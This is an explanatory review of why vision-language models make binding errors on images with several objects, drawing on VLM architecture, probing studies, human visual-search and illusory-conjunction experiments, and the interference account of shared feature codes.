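# The binding problem in vision-language models: why tasks with several objects fail

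## The binding problem and how a vision-language model processes an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. VLMs can describe a crowded photograph fluently but make mistakes on a drawing of two shapes. For example, given an image of a red square and a blue circle, a VLM may describe a blue square. The colour and the shape are both in the image, but the model has paired them incorrectly.

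A feature is one property of an object, such as its colour, shape or position. Binding means keeping track of which features belong to the same object, and a binding error assigns one object's feature to another. The binding problem is the question of how a system keeps objects apart when it uses the same set of colours, shapes and positions for all of them. Psychologists and neuroscientists first posed it about the brain, and people also make binding errors, called illusory conjunctions, when they have to answer at a glance. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that the binding problem also explains why vision-language models fail on images with several objects.

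The drawing and its twin, a blue square and a red circle, have the same checklist of features: red, blue, square and circle are all present. Their checklists of objects differ on every line. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines binding information as the information a model's internal vectors (lists of numbers) carry about the checklist of objects. A stricter version subtracts the information the vectors carry about the checklist of features. With exactly two objects in the drawing, the features leave one yes-or-no question open, which is one bit of information. The gap grows quickly with more objects. Huang and colleagues made test images of 18 objects each, from 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Identifying the objects in one of those images takes 39.9 bits, and a full list of its colours and shapes supplies only 7.0 of them.

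### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts, which the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) presents as a sequence. An image encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connecting module passes them to a language model, which processes them together with the question and generates the answer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of openly downloadable models, contains an example small enough to follow by hand. With an image 192 pixels wide and 96 high, with the red square in the left half and the blue circle in the right, the model first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 12 across and 6 down, 72 in all. Both objects are larger than a patch. A patch from the middle of the square is plain red, a patch from its edge shows a boundary between red and white, and neither shows a square on its own. The model has to put the square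 together from its patches before it can match the square with its colour.

This way of treating images goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, in which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed image patches instead of words to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each patch starts as 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour channels). The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position in the image. The resulting patch tokens go through a stack of layers, 16 in the smaller Gemma 4 encoder and 27 in the larger, and in every layer each token takes in information from the others.

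The mechanism for that exchange is attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines as a weighted sum. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query *q* with the key *k* of each token, divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

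weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there is one token per object, and a query that matches squares scores 2 against the square's key and 0 against the circle's. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the update is mostly red with a little blue. If the circle's key were closer to the query and scored 1, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. Every token gets some weight, so one object's colour can leak into the answer about another. Real layers run many of these selections in parallel, and each one is called an attention head.

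Dosovitskiy and colleagues also added one token that belongs to no patch. It collects information from all the others, and its final vector stands for the whole image. This summary token matters for reading the literature because much of the early evidence on binding comes from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions by scoring how closely one vector for the image and one vector for the caption point in the same direction. According to Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, binding requires such a model to score every feature in the scene above every absent feature, and every object in the scene above every absent combination of features. For the drawing above, "red square" must score higher than "blue square". CLIP usually gets the features right but often fails on the combinations. However, Huang and colleagues point out that VLMs generally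 pass on the full set of patch tokens. A failure of CLIP's single vector therefore doesn't necessarily mean a VLM will fail, even one like LLaVA-1.5, which *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes as a direct bridge between a CLIP encoder and a language model.

Most recent systems reduce the number of patch vectors before passing them to the language model. Gemma 4 pools each block of three by three patch vectors into one, so the 72 patches of the example become 8 tokens, four for the square and four for the circle. Qwen3-VL, another openly available family, uses a small neural network to merge blocks of two by two. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which gives the language model some visual detail from before the encoder's final layer. Using fewer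 tokens can lower accuracy. The maximum number of image tokens in Gemma 4 models can be set between 70 and 1,120. When Google DeepMind lowered it from 1,120 to 280, scores on questions about infographics fell from 92.0 to 82.8 for the 31-billion-parameter model and from 88.4 to 58.7 for the 12-billion-parameter model.

That 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns patches of 48 by 48 pixels into tokens, and the language model does the rest of the processing. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that in Inkling-Small, another encoder-free model, the caption that came with an image had little effect on the image tokens up to layer 10. The early layers were in effect acting as an encoder. For models like these, a claim that information is lost "in the encoder" has to refer to the early layers.

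The language model receives one sequence of tokens, some from the image and some from the question. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. How information from the image reaches the answer is less clear. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments that block attention between chosen tokens. In some, performance drops when the last token cannot attend to the image tokens, which suggests that information passes directly from them to the last token. Others indicate that visual information first moves into the question's tokens and reaches the answer from there.

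In at least one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, position links an object's colour to its shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, gave the model images of coloured shapes with unfinished captions to complete. Attention heads in roughly layers 18 to 21 computed the position of the object to describe next. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then used that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape from its patch tokens. When the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects at this later stage, the colour in the model's output changed accordingly, with an effectiveness of 93% to 99% depending on the pair.

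When a vision-language model answers immediately, its language model has to match features to objects for all the objects in one pass through its layers. If it writes out reasoning first, each new token brings another pass, and attention can focus on a different object each time. The encoder normally runs only once, though, so longer reasoning cannot recover information missing from the image tokens.

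Gemma 4 has a thinking mode that writes such reasoning before the reply, and Qwen3-VL comes in thinking and non-thinking versions. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) study a more specific form, in which the model writes the coordinates of each object in turn before it answers. A prompt can produce similar behavior. Campbell and colleagues told the models they tested in 2024 to describe each object in the image before giving a count, so even those models did not answer immediately. Whether a model reasons before it replies also complicates comparisons between generations. On MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, Google DeepMind reports 76.9 for its largest Gemma 4 model and 49.7 for Gemma 3, but only the Gemma 4 model was in thinking mode.

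### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about how these models work internally comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. To test for binding, researchers would run thousands of drawings through the encoder, save the vectors, label each drawing with the objects it contains, and train a probe to predict from the vectors alone whether there is a red square. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe succeeds on drawings outside its training set, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract.

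Each of Huang and colleagues' images contains 18 of the 64 possible objects, so a probe that always answers "absent" is right 71.9% of the time. They therefore report how much of this baseline's error a probe removes. A probe can still score low because it is too simple to extract information the token contains. On the same summary token, a linear probe (one that only weights and adds the token's numbers) removed 37.4% of the error in identifying objects, while a four-layer network removed 64.4%, so results from the linear probe alone would badly underestimate the information in the token.

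A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information found in its vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model its main limitation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a token may, for instance, carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

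Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probes can decode information a network doesn't use and fail to decode information it does use. They trained a small vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no errors on held-out images. They trained probes on its tokens, and also copied a token's vector from the run on one image into the run on another, at the same layer, to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the objects' patch tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the objects' tokens, but copying a vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The network was not a VLM and saw only very plain images, but one clear counterexample is enough to show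 that decoding information with a probe doesn't prove the model uses it.

A probe result is stronger evidence when an intervention supports it. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to count black stones on Go boards and used a probe to find the patch tokens that held a black stone. When they masked between one and five of those tokens, the model's count dropped by exactly the number masked. The probe had therefore found tokens the model relied on, at least for boards with as many stones as its training images had.

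### Four tasks and three accounts

The debate concerns four tasks, which Campbell and colleagues gave to leading 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In visual search, the model must decide whether a target is present among distractors, such as a green L among red Ls and green Ts. In counting, it must give the number of objects in the image. In scene description, it must list every object with its features. In visual analogy, it must choose which of two pairs of objects shows the same relations as a source pair, such as same shape and different colour.

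Researchers have offered three accounts of why models fail on such tasks. On the interference account, a VLM represents several objects at once with the same set of features, so their representations overlap and the model confuses one object with another. On the readout account, which Pang and colleagues defend for counting, the vectors hold the right information, but the model fails at readout, the step that carries this information to the answer. On the encoder account, the failure starts earlier, because the image encoder records which features are present but does not pass on, in a form the language model can use, which of them belong together.

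Four questions can help distinguish these accounts. The first is whether errors depend on the features that objects share or only on the number of objects. Shared features must matter if the interference account is right, while the readout account gives no particular reason to expect this. The second is whether the model's vectors encode which feature belongs to which object, as they must if the readout causes the errors. The third is whether people and models fail in the same way, since the interference account attributes both kinds of failure to one cause. The fourth is whether handling objects one at a time removes the errors. It should if the objects were only interfering with each other, but not if the encoder had already lost the pairing of red with square.

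## How people bind features: experiments and theories

Whether people and vision-language models make binding errors for the same reason depends partly on what people do when shown several objects at once. Psychologists have good data on this but have disagreed for more than forty years about how to interpret it.

### Search slopes

Much of the evidence comes from visual search. A person presses one key if the target is present and another if it isn't, while the experimenter varies the set size, the number of items in the display. Response time plotted against set size often falls close to a straight line, whose slope, in milliseconds per added item, is called the search slope. A slope near zero means that adding distractors barely slows the response.

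Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, showed six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always green Xs and brown Ts. In feature search, the target was a blue letter or an S, which people could identify by a single feature. In conjunction search, the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts. When the target was present, each extra letter added 3.1 ms to the search time in feature search and 28.7 ms in conjunction search. According to the fitted lines, people needed about 0.54 seconds to find the blue letter or the S among 30 letters and about 1.26 seconds to find the green T. When the card had only one letter, people were no slower to find the green T than the other targets. The delay appeared only when other objects had features that could be confused with the target's.

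When the green T was absent, the slope rose to 67.1 ms, a little more than double. Treisman and Gelade explained this with a simple model in which people check items one at a time, spend *s* milliseconds on each, and stop when they find the target. If the target is absent, they have to check all *N* items. If it is present, it is equally likely to come first, second or last, so they check (*N* + 1)/2 items on average. With *a* for the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the key:

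absent: time = *a* + *sN*

present: time = *a* + *s*(*N* + 1)/2

The predicted slope is *s* when the target is absent and *s*/2 when it is present. For the green T, the measured ratio of the target-present slope to the target-absent slope was 0.43, and the two lines together imply about 62 ms per item. In feature search the ratio was only 0.12. Treisman and Gelade inferred that people detect a feature target automatically when it is present, and look around a little before deciding that it is absent.

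A second experiment, with up to 36 letters, varied how easy the colours and shapes were to tell apart. The slopes from both experiments are:

| Target and distractors | Present (ms per item) | Absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue letter or S among green Xs and brown Ts | 3.1 | 25.1 |
| Green T among green Xs and brown Ts | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Red O among green Os and red Ns | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Green T among green Xs and blue Ts, in similar inks | 55.1 | 92.4 |

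Treisman and Gelade wondered whether practice would produce a dedicated "green T" detector, that is, a conjunctive representation, but found no sign of one. Two people searched for the same green T for 13 blocks, 1,664 trials in all, and their search times still rose linearly with set size.

### Feature integration theory

Their explanation, feature integration theory, has two stages. In the first, the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features automatically and in parallel across the whole scene, each kind separately. In the second, attention selects one location at a time and joins the features there into an object. Feature search needs only the first stage, so adding items hardly slows it, while conjunction search also needs the second and takes longer with each added item.

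The theory also predicts that people should sometimes know a feature was present without knowing where it was, because it holds that features are registered before they are tied to places. People should not be able to do this with a conjunction, because attention has to reach the right place before the features are combined. Treisman and Gelade tested this with brief displays in which people reported both what the target was and where it was. When people placed a conjunction target far from its true location, they identified it correctly 50% of the time, which is chance. For feature targets, the figure was 68%.

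### Illusory conjunctions

If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes join them wrongly. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested this in experiments published in 1982, and *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of them in detail. In it, people glimpsed a row of three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a target, such as a red N, had been present. When the display contained a green N and a red X, so that swapping colours would produce a red N, people wrongly reported the target on 35% of trials. When it contained a green N and nothing red, they did so on 22%. Misperceived colours and guesses can explain the 22%, so the extra 13 percentage points are the estimate of true binding errors.

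Prinzmetal then asked which features people are most likely to join. Twelve people looked at two rows of circles for about 80 ms and said whether any circle contained a plus sign. Some displays had a vertical line in one circle and a horizontal line in another. People reported a plus that wasn't there on 22% of trials when the two lines were in the same row and on 15% when they were in different rows, although the lines were equally far apart. When both lines had the same orientation and couldn't form a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Binding errors therefore depend partly on how people group the items in a display.

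Whether these errors come from a lack of attention is less certain. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, argue that the literature has treated two phenomena as one. Most reported illusory conjunctions involve neighbouring items close enough for crowding, the ordinary difficulty of seeing an item in peripheral vision when others are near it. In one earlier experiment, such errors occurred whether the display lasted 150 ms or 15 seconds, and whether or not people had a second task, so a lack of time to attend is a poor explanation for them.

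A smaller group of studies, including Treisman and Schmidt's, found errors between items too far apart to crowd each other. These errors are better evidence for feature integration theory, but they are harder to produce, typically requiring a very brief display, a pattern that replaces it immediately, and a demanding second task. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first attempts failed. They got the effect by closely copying a 1989 experiment by Cohen and Ivry, but it depended on where the target letter stood relative to the nearest digit, and hardly at all on whether the other letter was inside the attended region. The theory predicts that both letters should have to be inside it. Henderson and McClelland concluded that attending to a digit weakens the processing of a letter just inside it, towards the centre of gaze, and that colour from elsewhere in the display can then intrude. They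 accept that the errors occur but want to revise the theory's explanation of them.

### Subitizing and counting

People are also quick and accurate with small numbers of objects. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons estimated how many black beans had landed in a dish. He never made a mistake with up to four beans, but above that the spread of his estimates grew in proportion to the true number (Burr, Turi and Anobile, 2010, *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources*). In 1949 Kaufman, Lord, Reese and Volkmann flashed fields of dots too briefly for anyone to count them, and named the fast, accurate judgment of small numbers subitizing, after the Latin word for "sudden".

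Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, estimate that each additional item adds 40 to 100 ms to the time people take to enumerate up to about four items, and 250 to 350 ms beyond that. They proposed that vision has a parallel mechanism that can pick out a few items as separate things before people attend to them, and that people have to count when there are more items than it can handle. Burr and colleagues dispute that this happens before attention. In their experiments, having to attend to something else impaired subitizing, the fast enumeration of small numbers, but not rough estimates of larger numbers.

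The interference account also covers counting identical dots, because people have to tell the dots apart by position even though they don't have to match colours with shapes.

### Do search slopes show one-at-a-time processing?

Parallel processing can also produce the 2:1 ratio of slopes expected when people check items one by one, as the psychologist James Townsend showed in the early 1970s. Suppose a person processes all *N* items at once, with a fixed total capacity that completes one item every *s* milliseconds on average. Whenever an item is finished, its share of the capacity passes to the rest. The items then finish at average times of *s*, 2*s*, 3*s* and so on up to *Ns*. The target is equally likely to be at any point in that order, so the average time is *s*(*N* + 1)/2 when it is present and *sN* when it is absent. The serial model gives the same formulas, so response times of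 this kind cannot distinguish the two models.

In 1999 Brian McElree and Marisa Carrasco measured how accuracy in visual search built up over time. They signalled people to answer at once, at varying delays after the display appeared. Larger displays slowed conjunction search, but by less than item-by-item checking would require, and a parallel model with limited capacity fitted the data better.

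Guided Search, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues proposed in 1989, keeps the two stages and still requires attention for binding, but it uses the first stage to guide attention toward likely targets. *Beyond binding* (Scholte and de Haan, 2025) describes it as an expansion of feature integration theory. In the search for a green T, each item gets a score for how well it matches the target: one point for being green and one for being T-shaped. The green X and the brown T each get one point and the green T gets two, so attention goes to the green T early. Because the scores are noisy, a distractor sometimes scores higher than the target, and the slope depends on how often that happens. This explains why some conjunction searches are much faster than others, and why adding a third feature to the target's definition can make it easier to find.

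Also in 1989, John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys explained visual search without a special binding stage. In their account, search gets harder as the target becomes more like the distractors and as the distractors become less like each other. Conjunction search is hard for both reasons, because the green T resembles every distractor in some way and there are two kinds of distractor. The table above fits their account well, since the slope nearly tripled when the colours and shapes became harder to tell apart. Treisman and Gelade attributed the same result to slower checking of each item.

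They had also tested a version of the similarity explanation in a third experiment, where people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. Like the green T, the target resembled both kinds of distractor, but it differed from them only in size. The searches were slow, taking about three seconds in some conditions, but the time per added item shrank as the display grew, whereas for the green T it had stayed constant. This counts against the idea that resembling two kinds of distractor is enough to produce the green T's pattern. It doesn't settle the matter, because search for a single feature can also depend on the number of items. *Stimulus discriminability in visual search* (1994) reports a strong effect of the number of items when people judged orientation, almost none for colour, and an intermediate one for the fineness of a striped pattern.

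### How neurons might bind features

Some binding could be built into the brain's wiring. A neuron that responds only to red vertical lines encodes that red and vertical go together. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) calls such fixed combinations base groupings. They can't cover every combination, because with ten possible values on each of six dimensions, the brain would need a million detectors for the combinations, compared with 60 for the individual features. For new combinations, the brain needs some flexible way to mark which features belong together.

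In 1986, Christoph von der Malsburg and Werner Schneider proposed that neurons coding for the same object fire in synchrony. Timing would act as a label, so the brain could keep the features of several objects separate at once. Early recordings from cats supported the idea: neurons in the primary visual cortex synchronized more when they responded to one long bar than to two short ones. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* argues for this hypothesis and cites synchrony between groups of neurons up to 7 mm apart.

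Roelfsema reviews a good deal of evidence against the theory that synchronized firing binds features. In most recordings, fast synchrony disappears beyond a few millimetres, but the parts of one object can activate neurons centimetres apart. In one experiment, monkeys had to follow one curve mentally and ignore another. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronized than neurons responding to different curves, and one of the three monkeys showed no synchrony at all. In another experiment, mice detected a given number of extra spikes in visual cortex equally well whether the spikes arrived in a short burst or over 100 ms.

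Roelfsema thinks that neurons coding for the features of one object raise their firing rates together, and that this is what psychologists call attention to an object. In the curve task, neurons responding to the followed curve fired more, and the increase travelled along the curve. There is also causal evidence from mice. When researchers silenced the visual cortex just after its first response to an image, the mice could still detect a striped patch on plain grey but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured background.

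A higher firing rate can mark only one object at a time, so this proposal fits well with Treisman's claim that attention binds the features of each object in turn. But most of the experiments concern which lines or patches belong to one object, and they provide less evidence about how the brain pairs red with square when a blue circle is nearby.

### Is there a binding problem at all?

In 2012 the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo argued that the feature-binding problem is ill-posed because it assumes that the brain codes colour, shape and motion in separate modules, when many visual neurons respond to several features at once. Wolfe disagreed in *The binding problem lives on* (2012), and Di Lollo responded in the same volume.

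Scholte and de Haan have since argued more broadly that the visual system learns combinations of features that occur together in nature, and that illusory conjunctions arise because laboratory displays break those regularities. They point to their study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion. It found no consistent link between losing one of these abilities and damage to a particular region, not even between colour vision and the area that textbooks assign to it. The method did detect the known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions of the visual field, so it was sensitive enough to find at least some effects of damage to specific regions. They also say that deep neural networks have no binding problem because they never separate features.

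The stroke study is good evidence against a separate brain area for each feature, but the binding problem doesn't depend on separate areas. Take a neuron whose response to an object is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and let its responses to two objects add up. A red square and a blue circle give

(red + square) + (blue + circle),

and a blue square and a red circle give the same total. This neuron responds to both colour and shape, and it still can't tell the two drawings apart. It would need an extra response to the particular combination, and that leads back to the million detectors.

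The claim about neural networks is too strong. Roelfsema gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator, which sometimes drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe when asked for the reverse. The 2024 vision-language models that Campbell and colleagues tested also failed on displays of several objects.

Evidence from perception also counts against the sceptics. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* cites displays in which people see the wrong pairings of colour and movement. In a display that Wu, Kanai and Shimojo published in 2004, red dots move one way and green dots the other in the centre, with the directions reversed towards the edges. Viewers see the red and green dots at the edges moving in the same directions as those in the centre, even as they keep watching, so binding errors don't require a brief flash. Scholte and de Haan could still argue, though,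 that the errors come from using such unnatural displays.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Scholte and de Haan accept that unusual combinations may need extra processing and that attention can help with them. Roelfsema and Serre (2026) continued the exchange with a letter, *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision*, and Scholte and de Haan (2026) replied in *Beyond binding: specialization without segregation*. Both camps expect people to have some difficulty with arbitrary shapes in arbitrary colours, the kind of display researchers use to test vision-language models.

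### What this means for comparisons with models

Three findings about people are solid enough to compare with results from models. Searching for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts gets slower with every added letter, but added letters barely slow the search for a blue letter or an S. In brief displays, people pair features wrongly more often than they would by guessing. They report the number of objects quickly and almost without error when there are up to about four, but not when there are ten. The explanations for these findings are less certain, and several of them affect what a similar result in a model would show.

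The first difference between people and models is how long they can search. Treisman and Gelade's participants took as long as they needed, and in the first experiment they missed the green T on only 4.9% of the trials that contained it. A model that answers immediately makes one pass through its layers however many objects there are, so its response time doesn't rise with set size, and researchers have to measure how its accuracy falls instead. The closest human counterpart is a person who has to answer before finishing the search, as in McElree and Carrasco's experiment. Their limited-capacity parallel model also matches a single pass more naturally than item-by-item checking does.

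If Duncan and Humphreys are right about similarity, a model may succeed at feature search but fail at conjunction search only because the conjunction target is harder to tell from the distractors. To show that binding causes the failure, an experiment has to change which features the objects share while keeping the items equally easy to tell apart.

Crowding especially complicates the interpretation of illusory conjunctions. If most human binding errors happen between close neighbours because peripheral vision is coarse, then a model that swaps the colours of neighbouring shapes may do so because its image encoder is coarse, as the encoder account predicts. Swaps between distant objects would be better evidence for interference.

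## The interference account: several objects sharing one set of features

Campbell and colleagues trace the failures of vision-language models to interference between objects, building on an older idea about neural networks. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) call the simplest case of this interference the superposition catastrophe, a term from von der Malsburg. They credit Rosenblatt with pointing it out for neural networks in 1961.

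### Adding up features

A whole set of units that add up features has the same trouble as a single neuron that does so. Take four units, for red, blue, square and circle, and let each one add 1 for every object that has its feature:

| Scene | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red square and blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
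| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Later layers that receive only these four numbers can't recover the pairing, however large they are.

This is a compositional representation, which encodes every object using the same set of features. A conjunctive representation instead has a separate unit for each combination of features. With units for red square, blue circle, blue square and red circle, in that order, the two scenes are encoded as 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, so they are no longer confused.

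The number of units in a conjunctive code grows quickly, though. For the eight colours and eight shapes in Campbell and colleagues' analogy drawings, a compositional code needs 8 + 8 = 16 units and a conjunctive code needs 8 × 8 = 64. Covering nine positions as well raises these numbers to 25 and 576. Conjunctive codes also take longer to learn. A network shown one random object at a time needs about 22 objects, on average, to cover all eight colours, and about 304 to cover all 64 combinations.

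### Searching with a summed code

The summed code explains why some searches should be easy and others hard. In Campbell and colleagues' feature search, the target is a green circle among red circles. The green unit is 0 when the target is absent and 1 when it is present, whether there are 4 distractors or 50.

In their conjunction search, the target is a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Suppose each unit registers only whether its feature is present. The distractors alone switch on the units for red, green, L and T, so adding a green L changes nothing, and the target can't be detected from the code at any set size.

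The argument is weaker if the units count the objects that have each feature. With 25 red Ls and 25 green Ts, the units for red, green, L and T are all at 25. Adding a green L raises green and L to 26. There are now more Ls than red objects, so at least one L must be green, and a system that read the sums exactly could detect it. This method fails if red Ts can also appear, because a green L and a red T give the same sums as a red L and a green T. Campbell and colleagues' displays, however, contained no red Ts.

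So for these displays, the account must also assume that the units either don't encode how many objects share a feature or encode the number imprecisely. Imprecision would be enough. A readout with a 5% error can still tell 0 from 1 but not 25 from 26, and the second comparison gets harder as the display grows. Accuracy would therefore stay flat in feature search and fall in conjunction search.

### Why share features at all?

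The case for sharing features comes from *No Coincidence, George*, a paper by Frankland, Webb and Cohen that first circulated in 2021. Its title addresses the psychologist George Miller, who noticed in 1956 that people run into a similar limit, around seven, when they hold digits in memory, identify which of several tones they heard, or judge at a glance how many dots they see. Miller decided that the similarity was a coincidence, but Frankland and colleagues think all three limits are a consequence of generalizing efficiently.

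They reason that people reuse codes because nobody can learn a separate one for everything they might meet. Someone who knows that red berries are poisonous can be wary of a red berry in a shape they have never seen. With a conjunctive code, which represents each combination of features separately, they would have to learn about each combination from scratch. The drawback of reuse is that objects with shared features have similar codes, which makes them easier to confuse. In a later draft, Frankland, Webb and colleagues measure how similar two codes are by counting the elements in which they differ. If a code has 1,000 binary elements, split evenly between colour and shape, a red square and a red circle can differ only in the 500 elements for shape, whereas a conjunctive code could use all 1,000 to distinguish them.

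Frankland and colleagues expect people to build conjunctive codes for combinations they meet often, as readers do when they learn to recognise a string of letters as a single word. Treisman and Gelade's practised searchers showed no sign of building such a code, but this doesn't refute the theory, because it doesn't specify how much practice is enough.

### The trade-off in equations

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked out how much accuracy a system gives up in order to generalize. Their model sees *n* items and then a probe *p*, and picks item *i* with probability

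P(*i*) = *g*(*x*ᵢ, *p*) / Σₖ *g*(*x*ₖ, *p*)

where *g* scores how similar two items are. Attention weights have the same form. In the identification task, the probe is one of the items and the model has to pick that item. In the similarity task, the probe can be anything and the model has to pick the item closest to it, which stands in for generalization.

In the simplest version, *g* is 1 for two items closer than some threshold and 0 otherwise. The parameter *b* is the share of all possible items within that threshold of any given item, so a larger *b* means broader overlap. With two items, the results take only a few lines to derive.

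- Identification: the probe always matches itself. With probability *b* the other item matches too, and the model has to guess. Its accuracy is (1 − *b*) + *b*/2 = 1 − *b*/2.
- Similarity: the model is right whenever exactly one item matches, because that one must be the closer. This happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is 1/2 + *b*(1 − *b*).

With no overlap, the model identifies items perfectly but judges similarity at chance. Its similarity judgments peak at 75% when *b* = 0.5, where identification has also dropped to 75%. More overlap makes both worse.

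With more items, identification accuracy becomes (1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ) / (*nb*), which for large *n* is close to 1/(*nb*):

| Items | Accuracy at *b* = 0.1 | Accuracy at *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 86% | 47% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |

The experiments give partial support. Nurisso and colleagues trained an image classifier on bird species. When they put more weight on judging which species were closely related, the classifier got better at that but worse at telling the species apart. They also showed two VLMs, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a picture with a black shape in each corner and asked which shape was nearest to a red cross. Accuracy dropped when the cross was far from the shapes. This is consistent with a model that can judge similarity only up to some distance, but the task tests neither identification nor binding.

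A bigger limitation is that the model, as Nurisso and colleagues say, assumes non-compositional representations. Each item is a single point in a space, such as a hue on the colour wheel, so it has no separate colour and shape that could be paired wrongly. The equations show that similar items are easy to confuse and that confusion grows with the number of items, but they don't yet cover swapped features, as in the red square example.

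The trade-off also depends on imprecision. A system that compared items with perfect accuracy could make its similarity scores fall off arbitrarily steeply and do well on both tasks. Frankland and colleagues discovered this by accident when an early simulation showed the trade-off without any added noise. The cause was rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They take this as a sign that no physical system can escape the trade-off.

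### Is there a middle way?

Besides 16 shared units or 64 separate ones, a system could use codes that overlap partly. In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) studied such codes in macaques that chose between a gamble on the left of a screen and one on the right. The task posed a binding problem because the animals had to keep track of which value was on which side.

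Two offers can be told apart even if their codes partly overlap. Suppose that a left offer of value *a* adds *a* × (1, 0) to the activity of two units, and a right offer of value *b* adds *b* × (0.6, 0.8). An offer of 3 on the left and 5 on the right gives (6, 4). Swapping the offers gives (6.8, 2.4), so the two arrangements produce different activity. Dividing the second number by 0.8 gives the right offer, and subtracting 0.6 times that offer from the first number gives the left one. If both sides used (1, 0), either arrangement would give (8, 0).

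Johnston and colleagues showed that a simple decoder can recover both values exactly without noise, as long as the two directions aren't parallel. When there is noise, errors grow as the directions overlap more. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the second number becomes an error of 0.125 in the right offer, and it would become about 0.7 if the overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.6. Some overlap is still useful because it lets the animal apply what it learns about value on one side to the other. In recordings from 929 neurons, all five brain areas used different directions for the two sides, and four of them showed partial overlap while the offers were on screen.

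Campbell and colleagues argue that if extra training on scenes with several objects fixed a VLM's binding errors, it would do so by eliminating compositional representations, and the model would then generalize worse. The macaque results suggest that a network can instead separate its codes slightly and still generalize almost as well. It is unclear whether a VLM would do this under training, but the trade-off alone doesn't rule it out.

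### Do binding errors show that a model is compositional?

Greff and colleagues took the failures of neural networks to generalize as a sign that the networks don't learn compositional knowledge. Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, take binding errors as evidence that VLMs do have compositional representations. If a model used a conjunctive code, they argue, its objects wouldn't interfere and it would make no binding errors. Since VLMs do make binding errors, they conclude that the models' codes must be compositional.

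The weak step is the claim that a conjunctive code makes no such errors. A model with a dedicated unit for every combination could still make them because its image encoder blurs neighbouring objects together or its language model reads the wrong unit. Nurisso and colleagues' equations also produce a lot of confusion without any compositional code. A partly overlapping code like the macaques', which is neither purely compositional nor purely conjunctive, would also produce some binding errors.

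The kind of error a model makes matters more than whether it makes errors. Suppose a scene contains a green X and a yellow triangle, and a model reports a yellow X. Random noise in a conjunctive code would be just as likely to produce a purple star. If a model's mistakes keep recombining features that are in the scene, even when the objects are far apart, then the features of different objects must be mixing somewhere between the image and the answer. This conclusion is narrower than the one Campbell and colleagues draw, and it doesn't establish where the mixing happens.

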